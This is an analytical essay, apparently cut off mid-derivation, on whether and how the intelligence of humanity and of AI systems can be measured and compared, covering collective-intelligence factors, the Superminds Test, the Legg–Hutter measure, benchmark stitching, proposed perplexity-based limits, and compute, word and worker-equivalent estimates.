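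In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of people three reasoning tests. One factor accounted for the pairs' accuracy, and it correlated at 0.65 with individual intelligence. Social sensitivity helped, but members' intelligence and confidence mattered more, and equal turn-taking made no difference. Part of this correlation comes from the design, because one of the pairs' three tests was another version of the puzzle test used to measure individual intelligence.

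The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta used tests such as word puzzles, at which clever individuals do well, while Woolley's team included typing and shopping. Blanchard and colleagues cite a comparison by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, which have one correct answer. Ill-structured tasks, which allow many solutions, required several factors. Many of the tasks we would want a test of humanity's intelligence to cover are ill-structured, such as choosing which diseases to study or negotiating the end of a war.

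The original team now favours a more complicated account. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 1,356 groups and favoured a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. Such a hierarchy can still have a general factor at the top, as models of individual intelligence do, but a group's overall score could then hide a combination of good memory and poor reasoning.

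### Why c does not extend to humanity

Even if Woolley's team is right about everything, their method couldn't produce a score for the human race, because it relies on correlations between task scores across different groups. Humanity is a single group, so there would be no variation to correlate. Adding AI as a second group wouldn't help. Two points always lie on a straight line, so whatever the scores were, every pair of tasks would have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 (or an undefined one, if the two sides tied on either task).

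Applying the weights from small groups to humanity's results would not solve this problem, because humanity's c would then be almost entirely a measure of typing. In the first 2010 study, the average group solved 11 visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 3. The full puzzle test has 36 items, so no group of any size could score more than about eight standard deviations above that average. Typing has no such limit. The average group typed 596 correct words, with a standard deviation of 264. If a million people typed just ten correct words each, they would score almost 38,000 standard deviations above the average.

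The tasks are also designed for a handful of people. According to Rowe and colleagues, studies of c typically test groups of two to six for no more than an hour or two. In groups that small, everyone can hear everyone else, so it makes sense to measure how evenly they share the conversation. Giving everyone alive a one-second turn would take more than 250 years. Large populations cooperate through prices, laws, publications and chains of command, and none of the tasks tests those. Tasks this short also can't show whether a group can train its successors, or notice after ten years that it has been working on the wrong problem.

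Nobody has shown that the factor exists at the scale of firms or nations. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of this research, leaves out the wisdom of crowds because it belongs to a higher level of analysis. Even small differences in group size may matter. In the 2010 study, groups that took turns more equally had higher c. But in Blanchard and colleagues' study of pairs, those who gained most from working together shared the conversation less equally than the weakest pairs did. The tasks also differed, so size may not be the reason. Researchers can't yet say whether a result for five people holds for two, so they have no basis for extending it to eight billion.

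Researchers could in principle test larger units, such as countries, by scoring each one on a range of problems. There are about 200 countries, which is more than the 40 groups in the first 2010 study. The scores would probably correlate, but the resulting factor might be a measure of wealth, since rich countries tend to do better at most tasks that money helps with. Even if the test worked well, it would compare countries such as France and Brazil with each other and wouldn't measure how well they work together.

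Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosinski and colleagues, who gave a puzzle test to individuals who never spoke to one another, then took the most common answer as the group's. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145, and performance kept improving as the groups grew from two to 20. Taking the most common answer works when the right answer is more popular than any particular wrong one, as it often is in a multiple-choice test. But if only one person in a million can solve a research problem, the most common answer will be wrong however many people vote.

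Finally, c, like IQ, has no true zero, so no c score could support a claim that AI is twice as intelligent as humanity. Researchers set the average group's score to 0, and scores in the first 2010 study ran from −2.67 to 1.56.

### Whether the score means the same for AI

Woolley's OECD chapter, *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, discusses how methods for measuring group intelligence could help to shape and evaluate AI. The simplest way to apply these methods would be to give a team of AI agents the same tasks as the human groups and calculate the team's c with the same weights.

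The result would be hard to interpret. Typing had a correlation of 0.80 with c in the first 2010 study, presumably because three people who share one document have to divide the text and avoid interfering with each other's work. A group that types well can coordinate. A single AI agent can produce the whole text in seconds without coordinating with anyone, so its typing score is no evidence that it would negotiate well. The weights are based on how abilities correlate in groups of people, and those correlations may be different in machines.

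Researchers would therefore have to start again with many different AI teams, a varied set of tasks, and a later task to test whether any factor they found predicted performance. Finding enough different teams would be difficult, because most would run on one of a few models, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Any factor might only reflect which model each team used. This explanation would be similar to Bates and Gupta's, with the strength of the model in place of members' IQ. To rule it out, researchers could build many teams from the same model, vary only how the agents communicate, and check whether some teams still did better across the tasks.

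### The Superminds Test

Another line of research skips the general factor and asks whether a group does better than its members would alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, took this approach with MoltBook, a social media platform on which more than two million AI agents post and comment. Their definition of collective intelligence is

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the result agent i achieves alone on task x, and g is the result the group achieves when its members interact in manner I. The group has to beat its best member, so a group that merely recognises its expert and adopts the expert's answer fails.

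To test the platform, Li and colleagues added "probing agents", which looked like ordinary users. Each posted a task with a known answer and let the other agents respond freely. The tasks had three levels of difficulty, with the hardest taken from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The middle level used school arithmetic, with the necessary facts spread over several comments so that an agent had to read them all. At the easiest level, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

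| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | a correct answer on 4 posts |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 correct answers in 17 comments |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 correct continuations in 17 comments |

For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the exam questions to two of the models that commonly power MoltBook's agents. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly by itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The platform scored far lower, at 0.19%, mainly because almost no agents replied. The arithmetic results also suggest that the main problem was a lack of replies. Of the 12 comments that attempted an answer, 11 were right, so the agents could combine scattered facts when they tried.

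It is less clear whether discussion made the answers worse. Only 35 exam questions received comments. At least one comment was correct on four of them, and the thread as a whole reached the right answer on three. GPT-5.2 alone answered five of the 35 correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered seven. But when Li and colleagues ran the two models on these questions again, as the baseline for another experiment, GPT-5.2 got three right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got six. A gap of one or two questions is no bigger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

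The same problem affects the other experiment, which tested whether the discussions were useful even when they didn't reach an answer. Li and colleagues removed the comments that contained explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models. Three models improved, five did worse and one stayed the same, and most of the changes were three questions or fewer. The comments themselves are better evidence. Many agents responded to a hard question by praising it, and a model acting as judge rated 76.5% of the comments superficial or irrelevant and found correct reasoning in only 3.6%.

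Conversations across MoltBook, not just those under the planted posts, rarely went beyond a single round of replies, and popular posts attracted more repliers but not longer discussions. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone is not enough for collective intelligence. That conclusion is well supported for MoltBook, because two million agents that ignore one another can do no more together than separately.

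The experiment didn't test what two million agents could do if somebody organised them. Nobody had told MoltBook's agents to solve problems or given them a reason to. If a stranger posted 2,158 expert exam questions on a human social network, most would probably go unanswered too, but few people would conclude that humanity lacks collective intelligence. Li and colleagues deliberately excluded systems in which a designer assigns roles and makes the agents respond to one another. Those systems are more like a firm or a laboratory, and a better comparison for the well-coordinated human group in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

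An advantage of the Superminds definition over c is that it can be applied to a single group, without a sample of other groups. It needs only a task on which the group and its members can all be scored. Humanity passes on many tasks, such as building an airliner, which no individual could do alone. But the definition compares a group only with its own members, so it can't show which of two groups is more capable. A hundred copies of a chess program that always choose the same move fail the test because they play no better than one copy, even though each copy can beat every human player.

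## Single scores for machine capability

Comparing the capability of two systems requires a scale that can measure both. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general one.

### The Legg–Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

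Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in light of what has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pushing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total has an upper limit, so no environment can pay out endlessly.
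- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

"Universal Intelligence" gives the example of a game in which an agent guesses the number of heads when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds on average. If the coins are biased, a better agent notices and changes its guess. Υ adds up an agent's results over every possible game.

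*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and no limit on their complexity. Legg and Hutter therefore give more weight to the simpler ones. An environment with a ten-bit program gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a fifty-bit program gets about a trillionth of that. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that this heavily favours the simplest problems. A simulation of vaccine design or central banking would need a very long program, so success at either would barely change an agent's score.

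Nobody can calculate Υ. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment. That means running all the shorter programs, and some of them never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason the score is incomputable. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is also incomputable.

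The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. K differs between any two such machines by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. But K is an exponent in an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator could change that weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. A developer could design a reference machine on which its AI's best games had very short programs, and the AI might then outscore humanity. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to pick the machine with the fewest internal states. That would settle the choice by convention, but the tasks that are simple for such a machine needn't be the ones people care about.

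Legg and Joel Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, so they estimate it from a random sample of short programs.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses a language model as the reference machine and tries to detect ability beyond that model's own. It adapts the C-test, an older test based on a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. Of the 107 valid items, the method certified 51 with Qwen3-14B as the reference, 38 with a version of Phi-4, and 32 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, so the result still depends on the choice of reference machine. The items that can reveal superior ability are sparse and cover a limited range, although that range may include models much stronger than the reference. A test of whether AI exceeds humanity would need humanity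 as its reference machine, which is impossible in practice because eight billion people would have to take the test.

### Stitching tests together

A more practical approach starts from the tests that AI models already take. Each test is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones get almost everything right. The research group Epoch AI joins many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a technique known as benchmark stitching. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time:

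expected score of model m on test b = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability.

For example, take two tests with a = 1, and set the difficulty of the easier one at 0. Model A scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 88%, so its capability is 4. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the easy test. With many models and tests, software estimates the values that best fit all the results. Genewein and colleagues call stitching a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities.

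Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so you could add ten to every capability and every difficulty without changing any predictions. You could also stretch the scale if you shrank a in proportion. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for IQ. When Epoch launched the index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the 15% difference in scores doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

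No point on the scale represents humanity, and it is hard to see how anyone could add one. Individual experts could take the tests, but humanity as a whole would get a perfect score because people wrote the questions and the answer keys, and the formula converts a perfect score into infinite capability. Tests like this can therefore show that AI beats any one person, but not that it beats all the people who contributed to the answer keys combined.

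The formula also assumes that everybody finds the same tests hard. Someone who can count objects perfectly but knows no physics would do very well on a counting test and very badly on a physics test, so their place on the scale would depend on which tests Epoch included.

The index is more useful for comparing AI with earlier AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the ECI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

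Even this trend combines speedups that happened at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) breaks the ECI down by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Extrapolating either trend gives a future ECI score, but not a date for overtaking humanity, because there is no human score to compare it with.

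### Perplexity and the proposed limits

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. People can guess the next word too, so in principle perplexity allows a direct comparison between people and machines.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, or log-perplexity. You take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

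Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1:

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15

perplexity = e^1.15 ≈ 3.16

On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If it had given the last token a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the loss would have been 0.98.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use this number to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, the simpler process of training a model to predict a huge body of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a file takes less space to store when a program can predict most of it.

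Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures these losses on internal code that it keeps out of training.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | models begin to solve open mathematics problems |
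| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% | where Pachocki expects the next new capabilities |

The typical probability, e^(−loss), is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens. It rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open problems. Nobody could have deduced from that rise that the later models would solve such problems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

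Unlike IQ, loss has a true zero, which a model would reach by predicting every token with certainty. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 therefore means that the model could compress the code into 23% less space. But the calculation doesn't convert this ratio of file sizes into a ratio of intelligence.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These promises would be voluntary, unlike the legal thresholds discussed in a later section. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

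Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. They recommend measuring capability by perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But they don't give a number for the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed people. A limit defined relative to people needs a human score as well as a machine score, and OpenAI's published figures cover only machines.

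### The break in OpenAI's curve

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

A forecast based on this curve depends heavily on whether loss keeps falling at the earlier rate or the later one. At the earlier rate, loss would take more than three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. At the later rate, it would take between five and six months.

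The faster rate may not last. gw's Shortform (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied two years' worth of research at once. Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, much of the steep line reflects catching up, and progress should slow when OpenAI has used up the backlog. gw offers this as the default explanation without claiming to have proved it.

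The measurement may also be flawed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total surprise of 100 (the sum of the negative log probabilities). If one divides the file into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 1.00, but if the other divides it into 90 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.11. An uncorrected change like this could have hidden some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

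GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, yet their losses are similar. On this measure, OpenAI barely progressed between 2023 and late 2025, although reasoning models were making rapid gains on the ECI during that period. In 2026, OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply, but the ECI shows no matching break.

METR researchers have suggested that perplexity and capability measures may diverge because models differ in how well they use extra output. Perplexity tests a model on one token at a time, while many capability tests let it write thousands of tokens before it answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. Whatever the reason, "twice as fast" on one scale needn't mean twice as fast on the other, and neither scale is a better measure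 of the speed of intelligence.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a valuable research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

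Kaplan illustrates this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The Rupture Brief reports that both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The whole difference arose after pretraining. Kaplan expects that if labs agreed to limit only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which Anthropic warns "may be a more dangerous path".

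Loss can also mislead about pretrained models themselves. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that loss can be lower for the less accurate of two models. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.4, and every other token less, has a loss of 0.92 even though its top guess is always right. A second model gives the right token 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.05 the tenth time, when it gives a wrong token a higher probability. It makes more mistakes, but its loss is only 0.39 because it is more confident when it is right.

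Comparisons between companies are harder still. As Raschka explains, perplexity can show which of two models predicts better when both are tested on the same text, but OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. If one company's code is more repetitive, its models will have a lower loss without being any better. Kaplan says the two companies' scales can't be compared, so a common limit of, say, 0.70 would restrict them differently.

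A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are. A lab near the limit could choose test code that is harder to predict, or leave some code out of pretraining and teach the missing skills through reinforcement learning. Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the labs, having independent testers check models, and using regulatory scrutiny to deter manipulation. A test that no lab had seen would make models easier to compare, but testers would need access to the raw pretrained models and a way to adjust for differences in tokens.

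### How well people predict text

Even on a perfect, shared test, people could score below small language models. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports two experiments in which people did consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada. In one, participants guessed the next token of a text, and the researchers counted the correct guesses. In the other, participants judged how likely the true token was compared with an alternative, and the researchers used these judgments to estimate a perplexity.

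If lower perplexity made a system smarter than people, AI would have passed that point with GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI released in 2020, years before Musk and Altman made their forecasts. Nobody considered that model superintelligent. A rule against exceeding people on this measure would have banned it, even though it was too weak to be much use as an assistant.

People do badly at predicting the next word partly because the task is unlike ordinary reading. A patient who reads "The biopsy shows that the tumour is benign" cares about the last word, but the loss counts "that" and "is" just as heavily. A model can therefore score much better than people by learning thousands of small regularities in spelling, punctuation and phrasing, while remaining much worse than them at predicting the few words that require medical knowledge.

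The experiments also used a weak human baseline, since the participants worked alone and had little practice. A large team with a month to study each passage would probably predict better, though nobody has tried this. The team's tools would need a cutoff date, like those of DeepMind's 2010 group, because otherwise the team could train a language model.

### Humanity's First Exam

A machine that scores high on one scale can still fail at tasks that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study published on 24 November, tested for such failures with 544 questions that are easy to explain and easy for people to answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

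The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, those five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

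Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so requiring consistency would also lower their scores.

How much models differ depends on how success is counted. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When one success in four attempts was enough, all 12 scored between 98.5% and 100%. When all four attempts had to succeed, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A company choosing a model to read medical labels would care about the second measure, while a mathematician who can check every proof might need only the first.

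Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Models that contribute to research mathematics still misread pictures that people find easy. Under the every-task rule, failing on the coffee mugs alone could make a forecast false. These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers picked the questions partly for how surprising it would be to see a frontier model fail them.

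## Adding up computation, words and workers

Checking Altman's 2028 forecast about data centres requires a total for humanity in a unit that applies to both people and machines, such as an arithmetic operation, a word or the work of one employee. You can estimate that total by measuring one person and multiplying by eight billion.

### Computation

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. The method it gives most weight counts signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the estimate is 10^13 to 10^17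 operations a second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do a brain's work, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. One of the other methods, scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina, gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, though Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence.

On the machine side, Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the conversion: take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second, and divide it by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch analysis, puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. One H100 can do about 1.979 × 10^15 of these operations a second, so

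AI: 20.2 million × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^22 operations a second

humanity: 8 billion × 10^15 = 8 × 10^24 operations a second

In March, then, AI had about one two-hundredth of humanity's total. The date when it catches up depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, which multiply to 3.75. The wait is

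years = ln(humanity's total / AI's total) / ln(yearly growth)

If computation grows 3.75 times a year, a 200-fold gap closes in ln(200) / ln(3.75), or about four years. If a brain needs 10^17 operations a second instead of 10^13, the gap is 10,000 times larger, which adds ln(10,000) / ln(3.75), or about seven years.

Recent growth has been slower than 3.75-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 headline in its *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.6-fold a year, capacity would take nearly ten years to grow across the same range of uncertainty about the brain.

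| Operations a second per brain | AI's total as a share of humanity's, March 2026 | AI catches up, at 3.75-fold a year | AI catches up, at 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 50% | October 2026 | December 2026 |
| 10^15 | 0.5% | spring 2030 | autumn 2031 |
| 10^17 | 0.005% | autumn 2033 | summer 2036 |

On the lowest brain estimate, AI's total computation has either just overtaken humanity's or will do so this month. At the faster growth rate, data centres would catch up by Altman's deadline only if a brain needs less than about 2 × 10^14 operations a second. That is a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure and well within the range, so we can't tell from this measure whether the forecast is right.

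According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power, it matched 150 million, 1.5 million or 15,000 people. Better data on chips would hardly narrow this range, because most of Epoch's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of only about two.

An "operation" isn't a fixed unit either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes how AI chips have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do, so an analyst who switched from counting 8-bit operations to counting 4-bit ones could double AI's total for the same chips. The growth rate also depends on the unit. When Epoch measured capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips,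 it found 4.6-fold growth in a year instead of 2.6-fold.

Carlsmith also warns against treating the estimate as the brain's equivalent in operations. If the only bridge over a river is made of steel, you can work out how many bricks would be enough to build another, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to. Similarly, 8 × 10^24 operations a second would probably be enough to run eight billion programs as capable as people, if anyone had written such a program.

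Genewein and colleagues account for improving software by measuring "effective compute", which includes gains from more efficient algorithms as well as added computing power. They estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. That rate can't be applied to a ratio between chips and brains, because effective compute compares one year's algorithms with another's, and nobody knows which year's algorithms would be as efficient as a brain. If it could, AI would close a 200-fold gap in 2.3 years, by July 2028, which is before Altman's deadline.

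### Words

In February 2024, Altman posted that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, while all the people on Earth generated about 100 trillion. By those figures, people averaged about 12,500 words each a day, and OpenAI's models produced about one word for every thousand that people did.

AI use has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an Exponential View estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter and that the volume grows around tenfold a year. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb, the current volume is more than 320 trillion words a day, three times Altman's figure for people.

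Most of those words are read by the models, but Altman compared words generated. Epoch assumes that general use involves 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. If that ratio holds everywhere, models write about 36 trillion words a day. With 25,000 tokens of input, one of the ratios Epoch uses for AI agents, they write about 12 trillion. If the written total grows tenfold a year from May 2026, when Epoch published its analysis, it will pass 100 trillion between October 2026 and April 2027. AI may therefore be overtaking humanity about now by the measure Altman chose in 2024.

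Word counts are a poor basis for concluding that AI is about to become smarter than humanity, because they include the reasoning a model writes to itself but leave out people's silent thinking. A chess player who studies a position for twenty minutes without speaking adds nothing to the count, while a reasoning model working on the same position may add thousands of tokens.

The tokens also differ in quality. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman says they may come from bigger or smaller models, with more or less reasoning. He adds that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem fell about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4. To the extent that newer models save money by using fewer tokens, progress in AI lowers the token count.

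Epoch reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which it converts to about a million tokens of output per employee per day. In words, that is 60 times Altman's figure for the average person. If words were a good measure of thought, each employee would have gained the equivalent of 60 colleagues.

A company could also double its word total just by making its chatbot more long-winded. Weighting words by what customers pay for them would help, and the next section compares AI revenue with wages.

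### Worker-equivalents

Counting workers instead of words at least takes account of whether the machines get work done. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would consist of millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much in a year as ten million people, if the quality of their work were the same.

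To find out how many workers today's chips could replace, start with the number of copies they can run:

copies = tokens per second from all chips / tokens per second for each copy

worker-equivalents = copies × speed relative to a person × share of tasks done correctly × hours relative to a person

The first line comes from Epoch, which assumes that every Nvidia Blackwell chip sold by the end of 2025 runs Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch adjusted a theoretical calculation to fit 111 test runs on a closely related model, in which the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The result depends heavily on how much text is in the model's context, because the chips reread a stored record of all that text for every new token.

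| Text supplied with each request | Output from all the chips, tokens a second | Copies running at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed that Epoch assumes users would accept. Faster copies would be fewer.

The second line needs assumptions about the work. Suppose a copy finishes an eight-hour task in four hours but gets only half its tasks right. The speed and the failures cancel out, so one copy does as much as one person while both are working. But a copy can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each copy counts as 4.2 workers. The chips would then do the work of between 60 million and 2.4 billion people, compared with roughly 3.5 billion people in work worldwide. The lower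 figure is more relevant to office jobs, where a worker usually needs a lot of background to do anything useful.

These assumptions leave out the work of finding the failures. If half the results are wrong and a person needs one hour to check each attempt, each correct eight-hour task requires two attempts and two hours of checking. Checking the work of 60 million worker-equivalents would then take 15 million people working full-time. The share of correct results also depends on the length of the task. A model that gets half its eight-hour tasks right may fail at almost every task that takes a person a month, so the same chips could be equivalent to 60 million workers in one occupation and almost none in another.

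*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a worked estimate for one occupation. In March 2027 of the scenario, a leading AI company runs 200,000 copies of a coding model. The forecasters treat these as equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, or 1.5 million coder-equivalents. But they estimate that this workforce would make the company's progress on algorithms only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. The fourfold speedup is much closer to what people want to know than the 1.5 million, and it can't be calculated from the number of copies alone.

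The exact starting number will matter less if growth continues. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of tenfold annual growth in effective compute would multiply it by ten billion, so each copy running today could be replaced by more copies than there are people. At that rate, even 60 million worker-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become three and a half billion before the end of 2027. They add that the real number could be lower, because more advanced models may need much more computing power per copy and developers may use much of the new capacity for research instead of running models for customers.

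### Why copies do not add like people

Counting each copy of an AI as a worker assumes that a second copy contributes as much as the first. For some kinds of work, the second copy adds almost nothing because it makes the same mistakes.

Suppose you ask n advisers to predict next year's inflation, and average their answers. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. If you had m advisers whose errors were unrelated, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent advisers your n advisers are worth:

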